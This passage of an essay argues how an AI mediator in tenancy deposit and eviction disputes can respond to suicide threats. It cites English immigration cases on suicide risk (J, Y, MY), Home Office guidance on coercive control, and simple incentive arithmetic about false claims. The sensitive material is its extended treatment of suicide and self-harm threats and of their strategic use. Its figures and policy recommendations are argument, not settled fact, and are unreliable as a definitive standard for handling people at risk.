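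A judge can also put off deciding. Maitland Chambers' *Terry Simou v Michael Salliss & Ors* (2017) summarises an appeal in which the court thought that the trial judge, if he had dealt properly with a request to adjourn, would most probably have waited until the third day of the trial and told the party to get proper medical evidence in the meantime. That is a good model for a mediator, because it protects someone who is telling the truth but has no paperwork yet, and limits the delay a bluffer can gain to two days.

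### When the decision would cause the danger

The hardest cases for invariance are those in which a person says the decision itself will kill them. British immigration judges hear this from people who argue that removing them from the country would breach Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment.

The starting point is the Court of Appeal's *J v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005). J was a Tamil whom the Sri Lankan army had tortured. He attempted suicide in 2002 after the Home Office refused him asylum. His psychiatrist later saw a very significant risk that he would kill himself if he knew for certain that he had to leave, and a second psychiatrist broadly agreed. The first tribunal to consider this evidence observed that J's case was largely a warning that he would harm himself again if it refused him.

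The judges asked whether there were strong grounds for believing that he faced a real risk of inhuman treatment, and made six points about how to decide.

1. The harm must reach a minimum level of severity.
2. The removal, or the threat of it, must cause the harm.
3. The threshold is particularly high for harm that would happen abroad, and higher still if illness would cause it and not the foreign authorities.
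4. A claim based on suicide can succeed in principle.
5. It counts against the claim if the fear behind the suicide risk has no objective basis.
6. It counts heavily against the claim if either country has effective ways to reduce the risk.

J's lawyer argued that it should be enough to show a real risk that the decision would significantly increase the risk of suicide. The court rejected this easier test. Many bad outcomes, such as losing a job or a custody case, could raise someone's risk, so a decision-maker who applied the test more widely would find it hard to refuse anything to a person who was already unwell.

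J lost his case. The judges accepted that his uncle and doctors could manage the risk in Britain, and that he would have family support and treatment in Sri Lanka. They noted that nobody had asked the psychiatrists to take such protection into account. They also urged the Home Office to help J find out whether his family had survived the December 2004 tsunami before deciding whether to send him back. They were still worried about him, and their refusal had relied partly on his family's support.

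The sixth point is open to abuse, since a decision-maker who wants to refuse can always imagine some source of help. The tribunal in J's case remarked that his uncle could buy a ticket and accompany him on the flight. Nobody had raised this in evidence, and the uncle later rebutted it. The Court of Appeal called the remark unwise but treated it as incidental. A mediator that justified an eviction by pointing to a crisis line would make a similar mistake.

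Later judges softened the fifth point. In *Y (Sri Lanka) and Another v Secretary of State* (2009), nobody disputed that the two applicants had suffered torture and rape in official custody before they fled. The court ruled for them, holding that a genuine fear can create a real risk of suicide even when the danger that first caused it has passed. The fear must have some independent basis, which past trauma can provide.

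The Upper Tribunal's *MY (Suicide risk after Paposhvili)* (2021) confirmed that the six points still apply, except that the harm must now be a serious, rapid and irreversible decline in health that causes intense suffering, or a substantial loss of life expectancy. The person has to produce evidence capable of proving the case, and the government must then counter it or let them stay. MY, who heard voices telling him to harm himself, relied on three reports about his health, by a psychiatrist, a psychologist and Dr Elizabeth Clark. Dr Clark had considered whether he was feigning and found no sign of it. The psychologist said MY could not possibly have falsified his test answers, which is too confident, given how well untrained students feigned trauma symptoms in the questionnaire study. MY won on health grounds.

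The judges in MY also quoted a colleague's view that the risk must come from impulses the person cannot control and not from a voluntary act. This makes sense as a rule about entitlement, because otherwise anyone could meet the test by making a deliberate threat. But it would be useless as a guide to who is safe, because some of the prisoners who gave manipulative reasons for harming themselves had also wanted to die. A court can hold that a threat creates no right to stay and still put the person who made it under close watch.

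### Threats that control a partner

A person can use a threat of suicide to stop a partner from leaving. In England and Wales, repeated or continuous controlling or coercive behaviour towards a partner, former partner or relative is a crime if it seriously affects the victim and the perpetrator knew, or ought to have known, that it would. The Home Office's statutory guidance, *Controlling or coercive behaviour* (2023), lists threats of suicide among perpetrators' tactics, and messages containing such threats as possible evidence of the offence. The Crown Prosecution Service's advice to its prosecutors, *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship*, also lists these messages as possible evidence.

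A suicide threat should be taken seriously even when the motive is control. According to the Home Office guidance, research has found an association between domestic homicide and the perpetrator's suicidal thoughts, self-harm and threats of suicide. In police records from the Thames Valley, people who had committed serious domestic assaults were nearly three times as likely to be suicidal as other violent offenders. A strategic threat may therefore be a sign of danger to both the person making it and their partner. Mondaq's *Suicide threats as a form of coercive control* (2026) describes how such threats leave the partner feeling trapped and responsible, so the partner may be especially unlikely to object when a mediator starts using concessions to restore calm.

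Suppose the deposit belongs to a couple who have separated, and one of them writes that they will not survive unless the other moves back in. The mediator should address the writer's safety as usual, and also privately ask the other person whether they are safe and whether this has happened before. AFCC requires human mediators to screen each party separately for abuse before mediation begins, and to keep watching for it afterward. If there is a pattern of threats, mediation may have to stop.

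The mediator should not call the writer an abuser. One desperate message after a break-up is not a pattern, and the Home Office guidance warns that the victim may be the one who looks distressed or aggressive while the perpetrator seems calm. A model that had learned to associate suicide threats with abuse could easily accuse the wrong person. If a pattern of threats is relevant to the outcome, for instance in a dispute about children, someone with the training and records to investigate should assess it.

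### When the other person gives way

Even between strangers, a person may concede out of fear. A landlord who reads the tenant's message may give up 300 dollars to avoid ever having to wonder whether they caused a death.

Suppose that, in the earlier model of 1,000 disputants, one in five landlords who see such a message adds 500 dollars. A claim is then worth 100 dollars on average, which attracts 49 false claims and lowers the probability that a claim is true from 100% to 29%. If private handling prevented three-quarters of the messages from reaching landlords, the average gain would fall to 25 dollars. There would then be about 12 false claims, and the probability that a claim is true would rise to 62%.

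The mediator can restate its proposal, ask the landlord to confirm any higher offer the next day, and explain that it is attending to the tenant's safety and that this is not the landlord's job. If the landlord says they are paying only because they fear what the tenant will do, the mediator should hesitate to record a settlement. The landlord's consent matters as much as the tenant's, and fear can undermine it just as despair can.

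### What may change the decision

The English cases suggest a more exact version of invariance. A decision may change because of evidence about a relevant fact, assessed by someone able to check it, but should not change because of the claim alone. In the notation of the earlier test, the decision D(x, m) must still be the same whether the message m is distressed or neutral, but a hospital letter or a psychiatrist's report can become one of the facts, x.

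Whether distress is relevant depends on rules that exist before anyone makes a claim. If an AI mediator decides that hardship matters in a deposit dispute only after reading a tenant's message about it, it is rewarding the tenant for sending the message. Who can verify a claim depends on what is claimed. The mediator can read the dates on a hospital letter, but it cannot assess how likely someone is to attempt suicide and should leave that to a clinician who has examined them.

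The claim may still lead to evidence. For example, a tenant who mentions a breakdown may turn out to have been in hospital. The mediator can ask both parties at the start of every dispute whether illness, disability or hardship affected anything the rules take into account, so that people who volunteer such things have no advantage over more reserved people.

Checking restores much of the protection against bluffing. If relief is worth 500 dollars and one false claim in 20 gets past the check, a bluff is worth 25 dollars on average. But checks also reject some people who are telling the truth.

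### The burden of proof

Like any ordeal, rules that demand proof are hardest on people who are poor or ill. MY, for example, needed three expert reports, and the tribunal that finally allowed his appeal heard it in May 2021, six years after the deportation order. A psychiatric report could easily cost more than a $2,000 deposit.

One way to make evidence easier to provide is to ask each party for what it can most easily supply. In a passage that the Upper Tribunal quotes, the Supreme Court reasoned that a patient should provide evidence about their own illness and treatment, while the state is better placed to find out what care exists abroad. A mediation service could likewise ask the tenant for a single hospital letter and get everything else from the landlord's records. It could ask only for documents that already exist, and grant a short extension while the tenant looks for them. A tenant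 who was too ill to see a doctor would still have no letter. The service could let a human accept other evidence, such as a statement from a neighbour, though this would let a few more false claims through.

A second complaint is that asking for evidence is disrespectful. Miranda Fricker argued in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) that a listener who gives someone's word too little credit because of prejudice wrongs them as a person who knows things. A truthful tenant who is told that their word is not enough may feel wronged in this way. But a mediator that asks everyone for evidence makes no judgement about this tenant's honesty, and it asks the landlord for the carpet invoice too. Invariance also makes it easier to take people at their word, because the mediator has no need to question the tenant's despair when no money depends on it.

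That answer works better for the mediator's own conduct than for the conduct of the people who assess the evidence. Equal rules produce unequal results if assessors find some people less believable, as they seem to find women who apply for disability benefits. In J's case, the first official to hear the appeal did not accept that J had attempted suicide, and the tribunal later held that the official was wrong. J had medical records and a persistent lawyer, and many people have neither. An operator should therefore compare how often its assessors reject evidence from different groups, and have a second reader review every rejection.

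### Holding firm when someone may die

Refusing 800 dollars to a person who says the refusal will kill them seems heartless, whatever the incentives. The usual defence comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. There is little reason to pressure a negotiator who visibly has no authority to pay more. Similarly, there is little reason to threaten a mediator if everyone knows that the mediator cannot respond with money. This is another reason for the service to announce its rule before a dispute begins.

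Schelling's argument is about people who choose whether to make a threat. It doesn't apply to a tenant who is not bargaining and has accurately described what the loss will do to them, because commitment cannot deter despair. Commitment may prevent many false claims over a year and still lead the mediator, in a particular case, to refuse something that would have helped, which a person can find intolerable without misunderstanding the rule.

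Still, there are two arguments for the refusal. First, it concerns only the landlord's money, and the mediator can still give unlimited attention and help. Second, even if a tenant would be safer with 800 dollars, it does not follow that the landlord should provide it. An emergency grant from a charity or a public fund could meet the same need, and its staff could check the need without deciding who damaged the carpet. But this second argument depends on what help is available. Where no such fund exists, or the money would arrive after the rent is due, holding firm does people real harm, and the operator should acknowledge that.

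### The deposit and an eviction

In the deposit dispute, the tenant's statement that losing the money would make them harm themselves does not change the proposal of 1,200 dollars. But suppose the landlord had also charged 150 dollars because the tenant returned the keys three days late, reducing the proposal to 1,050 dollars. If the lease waives this charge in a medical emergency, a hospital letter covering those three days should restore the 150 dollars. The tenant need not disclose whether they were there for a broken leg or a suicide attempt, because the lease waives the charge in either case.

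The payment date can change as well. If the tenant shows that next month's rent is due on the first, the mediator may suggest that the landlord pay by the thirtieth, as it would for a calm tenant with the same rent due. Paying by then might keep the tenant safer than a larger sum in three weeks would, and it costs the landlord almost nothing.

An eviction is different because losing a home can itself create the danger. Suppose a tenant has stopped paying rent of 300 dollars a week and the landlord wants the flat back. The tenant says they will kill themselves if they have to leave, and asks for four more weeks. On the scale used earlier, where taking 800 dollars from the landlord counted as 100 units of harm, four weeks of lost rent (1,200 dollars) would count as 150. If the tenant has nowhere to go and the claim is true, the delay might avert 600 units of harm, so it would be worth granting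 if the claim were more than 25% likely to be true (150/600). If the tenant could stay in a sister's spare room, the delay might avert only 60 units, so it would not be worth granting even if the claim were certain to be true.

The answer therefore depends less on the tenant's sincerity than on where they would sleep, which somebody can check. The points in J's case are a useful guide to what else to check. A clinician who knows the tenant can say whether the eviction would cause the danger or the danger exists anyway, and whether there is a history behind the fear. A housing officer can say whether a room is available on the day, which is far more useful than assuming that some agency will find one.

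A mediator should not weigh that evidence alone. It can start the protective response at once, ask the landlord to hold off for the few days that a clinician and a housing officer need, and tell both sides which court or agency can postpone the eviction. If their evidence supports the tenant, the mediator can propose a later date and give its reasons in writing so that the landlord can challenge them. The debt should stay the same, because neither a suicide risk nor the lack of a spare room is evidence that the tenant paid the rent.
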